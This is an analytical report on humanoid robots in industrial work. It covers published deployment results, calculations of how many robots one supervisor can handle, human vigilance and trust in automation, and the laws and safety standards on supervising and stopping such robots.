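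Customers' decisions are probably better evidence. GXO, which has presumably seen how often its staff have to help the robots, plans to put Digit into two more US sites from early 2027, according to Simplify's *Agility Robotics*. This suggests the amount of help is at least tolerable. The plan doesn't show that the robots save money, because a large company may accept a loss on a few robots to gain experience with them. Future orders are even weaker evidence. GeekWire reports that the order figure Agility has publicised comes from one undisclosed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility reaching certain milestones.

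### Figure's 200-hour livestream

On 13 May 2026, Figure began broadcasting its Figure 03 robots sorting packages. The company had planned to stop after eight hours but kept going for 200. For each package, the robot had to find the barcode, pick the package up and put it on a conveyor with the barcode facing down. One robot worked while two others waited on their chargers. A battery lasts about four hours, so the run required about 50 handovers.

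The livestream took place at Figure's headquarters, not in a customer's warehouse. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, which summarises a Business Insider report, quotes an investor as saying that the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same packages. The livestream therefore tested the robots' endurance more than their ability to handle varied packages. If the loop held 100 packages, for example, the robots would have handled each one about 2,500 times.

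Reported package counts conflict, mainly because journalists wrote at different times. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, gives counts from the first two days. OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* and The Rundown Robotics give later counts, and Heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* gives the final total.

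| Hours | Packages | Packages per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | over 28,000 | about 1,170 | Jungco |
| 40 | over 50,000 | about 1,250 | Jungco |
| 72 | 88,000 | about 1,220 | OODA Loop |
| 110 | over 140,000 | about 1,270 | The Rundown Robotics |
| 200 | 249,560 | about 1,250 | Heise |

The rate is steady, so 249,560 is almost certainly the right total. Some sources give a lower figure of about 149,000, which was probably a count from the middle of the run, since the robots would have reached it after about 120 hours.

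Figure also compared a robot with an intern in an earlier ten-hour contest. The robot handled 12,732 packages and the intern 12,924, so the robot was 1.5% slower. The robot's average pace over the 200 hours was within 2% of its pace in the contest. This is a good result, and the only direct numerical comparison with a person among the cases described here. But an experienced sorter may be faster than an intern, and the published result doesn't compare their mistakes.

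Adcock said there were no failures in the 200 hours. Heise takes this to mean no hardware problem, while Jungco quotes the company's earlier claim of no downtime. Robots could still place packages the wrong way round without a hardware problem or downtime. Heise reports that robots dropped packages on the floor or placed them badly. The roboticist Ayanna Howard saw packages with the barcode on the wrong side, and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports a couple of sorting errors in the part of the first day that its reporter watched.

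*AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses*, an entry in an OECD incident database, reports that the robots also paused occasionally for errors, although the entry is AI-generated. Adcock explained that the robot's AI model triggers an automatic reset when the robot gets stuck. A reset interrupts the work, but it is not an intervention because nobody has to do anything. The claim of no downtime therefore presumably means that there were no long stops.

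Figure has given no error count in these reports, and a short viewing isn't enough to estimate one. At 99% accuracy, the robots would have made an error about every five minutes, or nearly 2,500 in all. At 99.9%, they would have made about 250. Someone who watched for ten minutes and saw one mistake couldn't tell which rate was closer to the truth. Errors did little harm in this test, because a badly placed package could come round again. In a real warehouse, a scanner might fail to read its barcode, and someone would have to sort the package by hand.

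Individual robots could have broken down during the continuous run, since Adcock said that a robot with a hardware or software problem could leave for maintenance while another took its place. Jungco counted a fourth robot joining the original three by the second day, though it may have joined the rotation rather than replaced a broken one. If nobody had to intervene during the 200 hours, the mean time between interventions for the whole group of robots was more than about 67 hours, at 95% confidence.

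Some viewers suspected teleoperation because one robot touched its head as though adjusting a headset. Figure says it used none, and TechRadar's reporter found the suspicion unconvincing. A policy trained on human demonstrations might well copy such a gesture. But a video can't rule out remote help, and Jungco notes that the results come from Figure's own broadcast, not an independent audit.

Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." Hurst has a point, since Digit was already working for paying customers. However, Figure showed its robots on camera for more than a week, including their mistakes, which gives outsiders evidence to check. A similar broadcast from a customer's warehouse, with every error and human action counted, would be far more informative than either company's totals.

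### Results from China, and Tesla's plans

Chinese companies have shipped most of the world's humanoids, and at least one has published a result from a production line. Xinhua, citing company figures, reported that the AgiBot G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour shift, which works out at one every 12.6 seconds. If the robot's errors occur at random, this is evidence of a success rate of at least 99.87%, which would be good enough for many jobs. But the figure comes from a single shift that the company chose to publicise.

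Xiaomi's eight-hour shift without a reported malfunction is harder to interpret, because the company wouldn't say how many parts its robots sorted.

UBTech, another large Chinese maker, has announced more about its production than about its robots' performance. It opened a factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 legged and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). This shows that the company expects strong demand, but not that the robots work well for customers, who might buy them for trials, exhibitions or collecting training data.

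AgiBot's executives describe 2026 as the year the industry moves from technical validation to large-scale commercial use, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The shipment figures partly support this, but most of those robots go to places other than factories. A large deployment could produce better evidence than any single shift. If 100 G2 robots worked a month of such shifts and AgiBot published every fault, customers would have a useful estimate of the failure rate, even if it was higher than the clean run suggests.

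Tesla's Optimus is at an earlier stage. According to a headline of 4 December 2026 on the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub, it will ship in 2027, so results from outside customers will not be available for some time. Makers can also test robots in their own factories, as Figure planned to do on its production line in 2026. Such a site can produce valuable experience, but the maker also operates the robot and reports on it, so no independent operator can correct an exaggerated claim.

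### What the narrow jobs have in common

These cases are good evidence that humanoids can work outside demonstrations. BMW confirms that a humanoid loaded parts for real cars, and others have worked for GXO and Schaeffler for more than a year. In each established job, the robot handles a small range of objects and puts them in a known place. The objects are easier to handle than items such as loose cables or clothing, although the tolerances at BMW were tight.

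Performance outside such conditions is much lower. Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. With a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour, the success rate was 9%. Factories that keep their parts, lighting and layout constant get much of their robots' reliability from doing so, and may lose some of it when they give a robot a new job.

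The evidence for humanoids is strongest on fixed, repetitive jobs, which complicates the business case because a purpose-built machine is most likely to be the better choice for those jobs. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) indicates how common conventional factory robots already are. Robert argues that a humanoid is worth using because it can move between jobs as demand shifts around the factory. That may be right, and AEON's trial in Leipzig is meant to test it. But the long deployments at BMW and GXO provide little evidence of how quickly a robot becomes reliable at its next job.

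The public record is also selective. BMW assesses a robot on paper, then tests it in the laboratory and in a short deployment, and only robots that pass these stages reach a pilot. Toyota evaluated several robots and announced one. These are sensible ways to choose a machine, but the published cases are probably better than a typical attempt to put a humanoid to work as a result.

Companies may keep intervention counts private because competitors could learn from them or because a customer may not want others to know how its line performs. A missing count doesn't imply a bad one, but a prospective buyer should still ask for it, along with the number of cycles, the time each intervention took and the number of people on hand. Figure and Hexagon both say they track interventions, so at least those two should be able to provide the counts.

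In the table below, a dash means that the announcements and reports cited above give no figure or description.

| Case | Output | Speed against people | Success rate | Interventions | Barrier | Staff with the robot | Main source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 02 | 90,000+ parts in 1,250+ hours | — | — (target above 99%) | — (target zero per shift) | workcell around the fixture | — | Figure and BMW |
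| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 03 | — | — | — | — | — | — | Figure and BMW |
| BMW Leipzig, AEON | — | — | — | — | — | — | BMW and Hexagon |
| GXO, Digit | 100,000+ totes in about 16 months | — | — | — | workcell | — | Agility |
| Schaeffler, Digit | one trip a minute, eight hours a day | — | — | — | plexiglass | one contractor watching | press reports |
| Toyota Canada, Digit | — | — | — | — | workcell | — | Agility and Toyota |
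| Livestream, Figure 03 | 249,560 packages in 200 hours | 1.5% slower than an intern, in a separate test | — | — ("zero failures" claimed) | — | — | Figure |

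## How many robots one person can supervise

A factory that pays an attendant to watch each humanoid full-time will probably lose money on it, so each supervisor has to look after several. The number depends on how long a robot can work alone, how long it takes to help one, and how well people cope with the job.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without anyone's attention, and interaction time is how long one act of help takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two in 2003 to estimate how many robots one person can operate at once, which they called fan-out:

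fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The first term counts the robots a person can help while one robot works alone, and the 1 is that robot itself.

If a humanoid on the 84-second BMW job succeeds in 99% of cycles and needs a person for every fault, it works for about 140 minutes between faults. If each fault takes 5 minutes to fix, the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is 140/5 + 1 = 29. The best policy in Tommoro's hour-long test ran for 137 seconds between resets, so the fan-out would be about 3 if each reset took one minute.

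Neglect time can be shorter than the mean time between interventions. If a robot starts placing parts crookedly at ten o'clock and nobody notices until eleven, its neglect time ended an hour before the intervention.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that the formula applies to identical robots. The formula also assumes that the robots work independently, that the supervisor knows immediately which one needs help, and that two calls never come at the same time. The same paper cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots.

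Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots. Eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots available to find 10 targets in a maze. With the simplest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, a person kept an average of 1.5 working at once. With robots that planned a way round nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A tidier workplace may therefore let one person supervise more of the same robots. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, their fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, because they reached the next obstacle sooner. None of the simulated robots could crash or break, so real ones would probably do worse.

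People also step in early if they don't trust a robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots one person could supervise, and the error grew as people's estimates moved further from the robot's real ability. For example, if a robot can work alone for an hour and each visit takes 3 minutes, the original formula gives 21 robots, but a supervisor who leaves each one alone for only 20 minutes at a time can manage about 8.

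### Twenty robots and one supervisor

Suppose one person supervises 20 robots, and each needs 3 minutes of help every 2 hours. The supervisor then gets 10 calls an hour, which take 30 minutes. If each robot needs help every hour instead, the calls take the full 60 minutes. The formula then gives a fan-out of 21, which implies that 20 robots should still be just manageable.

In practice, calls come at irregular times, and a supervisor can't use ten idle minutes now to handle three robots that stop together later. The table uses a standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer. The model assumes that the time between calls and the length of each call vary at random, and that a stopped robot makes no new calls.

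| Each robot works alone for | Help needed per hour if no robot waited | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Robots stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 48% | 2.3 minutes | 0.9 |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 84% | 8 minutes | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 99.8% | 27 minutes | 10 |

In the second row, the supervisor still gets a few free minutes, but only because an average of three robots are standing still. Doubling the number of calls per robot more than tripled the wait. Waits stay short when the supervisor is idle for half the shift, and a manager who added robots to fill that time would lengthen them.

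Simulations of hospital delivery robots suggest that staff who are idle about half the time may still not be free when they are needed. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), transport staff were busy 47% of the time without robots. Adding two robots was supposed to make the service faster, but the robots needed help from the same staff, and the share of late requests rose slightly, by 0.37 percentage points overall and 0.82 points for urgent requests.

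*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) finds that robots harmed service more when staff were scarce. Under one way of assigning work, the robots called for help about 2.5 times per mission. Cutting the roster to 44 people more than doubled the increase in delays that the robots caused. When missions needed little staff time, using more robots no longer made service worse. A factory that expects line workers to rescue robots between their own tasks could see the same pattern.

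### When faults come together

The queueing model assumes that robots fail independently, but a software update or a bad batch of parts can affect all of them at once. If an update stops 20 robots and one person restarts them in turn, taking 3 minutes each, the last one waits 57 minutes and the fleet loses 10.5 robot-hours in total. Bad parts may be worse because the faults recur. If each of the 20 robots needs 3 minutes of help every 15 minutes, four people would have to work without a break to keep up.

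Driverless taxis have had this problem on a large scale. In December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

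*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives Waymo's count of 1,593 stops longer than two minutes, made by 829 cars in 11 hours. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Fortune (2025) quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure".

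In another mass stoppage, nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026).

Robots can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some of the San Francisco robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars may have had to be freed first. The ARMADA system of Yu and colleagues always sends an operator to the robot that has waited longest, but in a narrow aisle a different robot could need help first because it is blocking the others.

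Waymo can now deal with the shared cause once, by alerting the whole fleet to a regional outage so that cars don't need to send a request about each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A factory could similarly pause every robot that uses a bad batch, or restore the old software on all of them with one command.

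### Published staffing ratios

None of the humanoid makers or customers in the cases above have published a measured number of robots per supervisor in production. The closest figure is one contractor watching one Digit at Schaeffler. According to an article in The Robot Report, one person can supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only for unusual situations, but this is a general claim, not a result from a named site.

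Robots in training have needed more attention than that. Yu and colleagues say that most systems that learn from human corrections are limited to about one robot per operator. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots, or six robots per person. One walked the floor, watching the robots, resetting scenes and signalling when a robot needed help. The other, a trained teleoperator, took control from a fixed station. Dividing the work this way reduced switching between tasks, and only one of the two needed the expensive training. The robots succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on four tasks, so they still failed far more often than most production lines could accept.

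One person can supervise more robots when the jobs are simpler. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an employee describes controlling 20 or more warehouse picking arms from one station. Some calls take a single click, for example to confirm that a tote is empty.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. At 400,000 rides a week, each assistant on duty covers about 34 rides an hour. *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* (Wong) cites a much lower Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker, rising to 26 by 2035. That estimate may be lower partly because it counts all employees instead of only those on duty, since filling one post around the clock takes at least four people.

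Humanoids are fairly similar to robotaxis in how their calls for help arrive, but less similar in the help they need. A car can often continue once it gets advice. Even in the blackout, 96% of Waymo's long stops ended without anyone having to fetch the car. A humanoid with a wedged tote usually needs someone to walk over and free the tote by hand.

Suppose 100 humanoids each call for help once every 2 hours, for a total of 50 calls an hour. A remote operator resolves 40 of them in 1 minute each, and the other 10 each take a floor attendant 6 minutes. One operator can handle the remote calls, but the floor calls require 60 minutes of work each hour, so the site needs two attendants if each is to be free half the time. The company could truthfully advertise 100 robots per remote operator, but the site has only about 33 robots per person when the attendants are counted.

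Staffing figures also don't show how often the machines need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office asked refused to disclose this. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's assistants are mostly idle or close to their limit.

### Attention, trust and skill

These calculations assume that the supervisor notices each problem and knows what to do. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested the first assumption in experiments published in 1948. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial one small step per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that.

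Watching a factory is less dull than watching a blank dial, and a fallen robot is much easier to notice than a double step, so Mackworth's percentages don't carry over directly. But the events in his test were far more frequent than robot faults would be at 99.99% success. At that rate, a person watching a single robot on the BMW job would see a fault about once in 23 shifts.

People also tend to stop checking a machine that usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system's reliability stayed constant noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. A supervisor with 20 robots is more like the volunteers who also had to fly.

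A humanoid's shape may add to the problem. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human-like appearance leads people to expect understanding that the robot doesn't have. For instance, a line worker might assume that a robot facing a crooked part has noticed it.

*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on drones, cites research linking larger fleets to heavier workloads and a poorer grasp of the situation. Many control stations make it even harder to keep track of a fleet by splitting camera images, maps and status readings into separate views.

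A supervisor who does notice a fault may be out of practice at handling it. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then lose the skills they rarely use, yet the problems left to them are the difficult ones. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

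Bainbridge's paper makes its case without an experiment, but remote assistants at the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai describe a similar change. Wong reports that the company's cars used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, but now usually drive around it. The assistants now spend more of their time on unusual cases and nervous passengers. New staff train for about a month and then typically spend six months under one-on-one supervision. As routine calls become rarer, new staff will handle fewer of them during those six months.

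Robots become harder to supervise by watching as they become more reliable. Someone watching a robot on the BMW job with a 99% success rate sees a fault every couple of hours and gets regular practice at fixing faults. If the success rate were 99.99%, the same person would rarely see one and may fumble the repair when it is needed. It makes more sense to have sensors and software alert a person who is doing other useful work.

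Because a robot won't alert its supervisor to a failure it hasn't detected, the supervisor needs better checks rather than more time watching the robot. A supervisor who measures ten finished parts every hour has a definite task with a result each time, and is more likely to find a crooked part than someone who has been watching the robot for hours.

### Designing the supervisor's job

Alarms that include context, such as a video clip, are probably the most useful remedy because they shorten every call. Olsen and Wood divide an interaction into four steps: choosing the robot, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. When they shrank the display so that people had to scroll, the effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%, depending on the type of robot. A video clip should shorten the first two steps. In the queue of 20 robots that each call once an hour,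 cutting the average call from 3 minutes to 2 would reduce the average wait from 8 minutes to 2.5.

Where someone does have to watch, having two people take turns works. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. In a factory, each person can do floor work during the half hour away from watching. This gives up some of the benefit of HELP's specialised roles, since both people need training as operators, but either can then cover for the other.

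Drills can replace some of the lost practice. If a group of 20 robots has 10 falls a year that need a hoist, and five supervisors share the shifts, each supervisor handles only two a year on average. Practising with a switched-off robot every month or two would be cheap. Bainbridge recommended simulators to practise for rare faults, and airlines use them this way. There is little direct evidence from factory robots.

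Sites should also rehearse handling many faults at once. SFMTA wants regulators to require driverless-taxi companies to test their emergency plans in exercises with city agencies. It had some warning of the December backlog during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

A limit on the number of robots per person is simple to check. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, and have since loosened the rule. But three unreliable robots can need more help than thirty good ones, so a limit based on workload would be better. For example, the robots could take up no more than half of a supervisor's time in the busiest hour, with a second person on call for bad days. The number of robots per person could then rise as the robots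 improve, and fall again after an update or a change of product.

Supervisors need the authority to stop the line without being penalised for it. Toyota has long let assembly-line workers pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the problem isn't solved in time. A supervisor whose bonus depends on output is likely to leave a robot that may be faulty running until the end of the shift. Recording the stop against the fault rather than the person who reported it removes some of the pressure to do so.

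## What law and safety standards require

None of the laws and standards described here limits how many humanoids one person may supervise. Some require a supervisor, more require a way to stop the robot, and others require only that the company keep the risk acceptable by whatever means it chooses.

Laws are binding, and inspectors and courts can enforce them. Safety standards are written by committees of makers, users and safety engineers, and companies normally follow them by choice. But customers write standards into contracts, and courts and inspectors treat them as a guide to what a careful company does. In the European Union, a machine that meets an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. China has both recommended national standards and mandatory ones, which have the force of law.

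| Text | Legal force | Human supervisor | Means of stopping the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general duty of employers | binding | only if a serious hazard calls for one | only if a serious hazard calls for one |
| EU Machinery Regulation | binding from 20 January 2027 | yes, for machines that travel autonomously, but without constant watching | yes, with narrow exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | binding for high-risk AI from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | yes | yes |
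| ISO 10218 | voluntary | no | yes |
| Chinese ethics guidelines for robot research | guidance | yes | yes |

### The missing standard for robots that balance

The international standards body ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots with actively controlled stability. MTA, a British manufacturing technology association, explained in 2025 why it was needed. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration into a site, but not the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

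ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* allows these robots to have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but requires them to work where public access is restricted or prohibited. A separate ISO working draft covers other industrial mobile robots and leaves self-balancing ones to ISO 25785-1.

The standard excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a person drives by remote control all day, but it does cover one that walks by itself and needs occasional teleoperation. Because the exclusion concerns only travel, the standard also seems to cover a robot that walks autonomously while a person controls its hands.

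ISO 25785-1 also excludes some industrial jobs, including work in freezers and the handling of acids or molten metal. A frozen-food warehouse would have to assess the extra risks from cold separately. The standard covers only the robot. A planned second part will cover integration, which includes many of the decisions that affect supervisors, such as where to put barriers and how to reach a fallen robot.

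In mid-2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, which committee members were reviewing before a wider ISO vote. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a components supplier that takes part in the work, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025. On that schedule, the standard would be published in about mid-2028. A European version has been in preparation since January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. It could eventually help makers show that they comply with EU machinery law, but only if the European Commission cites it.

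### What companies can use in the meantime

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the finished installation. It requires an emergency stop and protective stops, such as one that triggers when someone opens a gate. The integrator, the company that turns a robot into a working installation, must assess the risks of the whole task, including clearing jams and maintenance. The standard doesn't require anyone to watch the robot during normal work.

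ANSI/A3 R15.08 is the American standard for industrial mobile robots, including those that carry an arm. It covers travel hazards that a fixed arm does not pose, such as a robot meeting a person in an aisle. Together the two standards cover much of what a humanoid does, but not keeping it upright. A planned American technical report, TR R15.108, will address robots that balance. A technical report usually gives guidance instead of requirements, so a committee can revise it more easily as experience grows. Agility Robotics is helping lead the work on both TR R15.108 and ISO 25785-1.

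ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in safety functions, such as a neural network that detects people. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. It will not settle how often a robot may fall, which also depends on the floor and the load.

### The general duty in the United States

American law has no workplace-safety regulation specifically for robots. The main rule is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees. To prove a violation, the workplace-safety agency OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

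If a humanoid fell on one of the employer's own workers in an open aisle, OSHA would have a strong case under the general duty clause, even though no regulation mentions humanoids. The industry knows that humanoids fall, a 66-kilogram robot can cause a serious injury, and a barrier would have been feasible. If the same robot kept dropping parts inside a closed workcell, the employer would have a production problem but probably no violation. The clause therefore requires a supervisor or a stop button only when it is a feasible way to deal with a serious hazard.

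Voluntary standards matter under the general duty clause because they help show that a hazard is recognised and that a remedy exists. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* links the company's choice of standards for Digit directly to the clause.

OSHA's lockout rule applies to many interventions. When an unexpected start could injure someone servicing a machine, the employer must isolate its energy sources and make any stored energy safe. A humanoid's stored energy includes the energy it would release in a fall, which remains after the robot is switched off. An attendant therefore has to get the robot to sit, or support it with a stand or hoist, before working within its reach. The rule has an exception for minor, routine tasks during production if other measures protect the worker, but lifting a fallen robot is unlikely to qualify.

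According to Agility, the laboratory's inspection of Digit described earlier took place on a customer's production line and covered mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards. A field evaluation, which examines equipment where it is installed, is better evidence than a test on an empty floor because the real conveyor, gate and workers' routes are present. But it provides little evidence about safety at other sites.

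The standards Agility lists for its Digit robot cover risk assessment, safety controls, guards, industrial robots and mobile robots. None is mainly about balancing robots, so a company can meet them all without showing how often its robot falls.

Agility also reports bipartisan efforts in Congress towards regulation similar to Europe's. For each installation, American employers still have to apply a general 1970 law and machine rules that predate humanoids.

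### The EU's supervisory function

The European Union has a much more direct rule on human supervision. Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Agility plans general sales of Digit 5 for late 2027, so the new regulation would cover any European sales.

The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. A humanoid that walks between a press and a conveyor appears to fit this definition. Such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance and alerts them to dangerous or unforeseen situations. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

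The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operating. A remote operator therefore can't lawfully use this function to restart a robot just because a dashboard light is green. Teleoperating the robot's arms goes beyond the supervisory function, so the maker must meet the Regulation's other requirements for controls.

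EU law requires a supervisor but not constant supervision. One person could supervise 20 humanoids if the alerts and views of the area were good enough. The Regulation does not require the supervisor to have enough time to answer alerts promptly, but an employer that ignored the supervisor's workload could breach its general duty to keep workers safe.

Most machines must also have an emergency stop. It must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. For a humanoid, this wording favours a controlled stop over an immediate power cut. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt, but this exemption probably does not cover a humanoid that can sit down.

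### Rules for machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation also requires control systems with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. Makers must also enable a log of interventions and new safety-software versions for five years. "Intervention" here means a change to the software, so the requirement doesn't cover an attendant's visit to a stuck robot.

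An independent body must assess a system before sale if it has self-evolving behaviour and uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. For Digit 5, this requirement could apply to the network that detects people, but not to a policy that only moves totes. Keeping the learned policy outside the safety system, as in the design described earlier, therefore has a legal advantage as well as a technical one.

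Makers may dispute what counts as self-evolving. If a network learns from millions of images at the factory and then stays fixed until the next update, one reading is that it no longer evolves. Another is that it still counts, because its behaviour came from learning and regular updates continue the process. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a network that overlooks a crouching person is equally dangerous whether or not it is still learning. A maker that relied on the first reading would take a considerable risk.

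### What human oversight means in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the fullest legal account of human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override or disregard its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

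Someone at a screen provides oversight in this sense only if they are able to notice malfunctions and have the authority to intervene. A supervisor who can't tell that a robot has misplaced its parts cannot notice that malfunction, and one who loses a bonus for stopping the line arguably lacks the authority to stop it. The words "safe state" also matter because a humanoid may still be falling after its motors are turned off.

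A factory humanoid does not automatically come under Article 14. The original Act treated AI as high-risk when it was a safety component of a product, including machinery, that needed an independent assessment. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. They also stopped the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to AI in machinery. The Commission is to add requirements for such AI under the Machinery Regulation instead, which should spare makers from following two overlapping sets of rules. Until it does, the supervisory function is the more important requirement for a humanoid.

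Article 14 could still apply to software used alongside the robot. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their individual behaviour. Fleet-management software might qualify if it sent difficult calls to the supervisors it rated fastest, but probably not if it only sent each call to the nearest free person.

### China's recommended and mandatory standards

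China has published the most standards specifically for humanoids, though its first national ones are voluntary. Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes six recommended standards that take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, planning, motion control, handling and simulated testing.

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of their figures. A robot must update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. The falling robot in the pendulum model leans about 7% further in 20 milliseconds, so a controller that meets the limit has time for many corrections before a fall. The robot must also succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps when the objects are rigid, and 85% when they are soft or fragile.

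A robot that barely met the 90% requirement would miss about 43 grasps in a 428-cycle shift. E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the motion-control standard, calls the figures "a floor, not a ceiling". They should help buyers compare robots, but meeting them doesn't show that a robot needs little supervision.

The suggested top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second. In the earlier example of a robot and a person walking towards each other, slowing the robot from 1 to 0.5 metres per second would cut the detection distance from 2.6 to about 1.3 metres if it braked equally hard. But the limit does almost nothing about falls, because a 66-kilogram robot walking at that speed has about 8 joules of kinetic energy, compared with the 520 joules it releases by falling over.

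China's clearest text on human control is a set of ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots, which the science ministry released on 30 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), developers must keep robots under effective human supervision and give people a way to take over and to pause, adjust or end the robot's actions. Highly autonomous robots need a dedicated supervision mechanism that sets out which decisions they can make alone and which ones a person must confirm.

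In Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), Li Tao of Nankai University describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene, which is close to the idea behind Article 14. The guidelines also require developers to repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change of use. This rule would also be sensible for factories, but the guidelines apply to research and development, not to the staffing of a production line.

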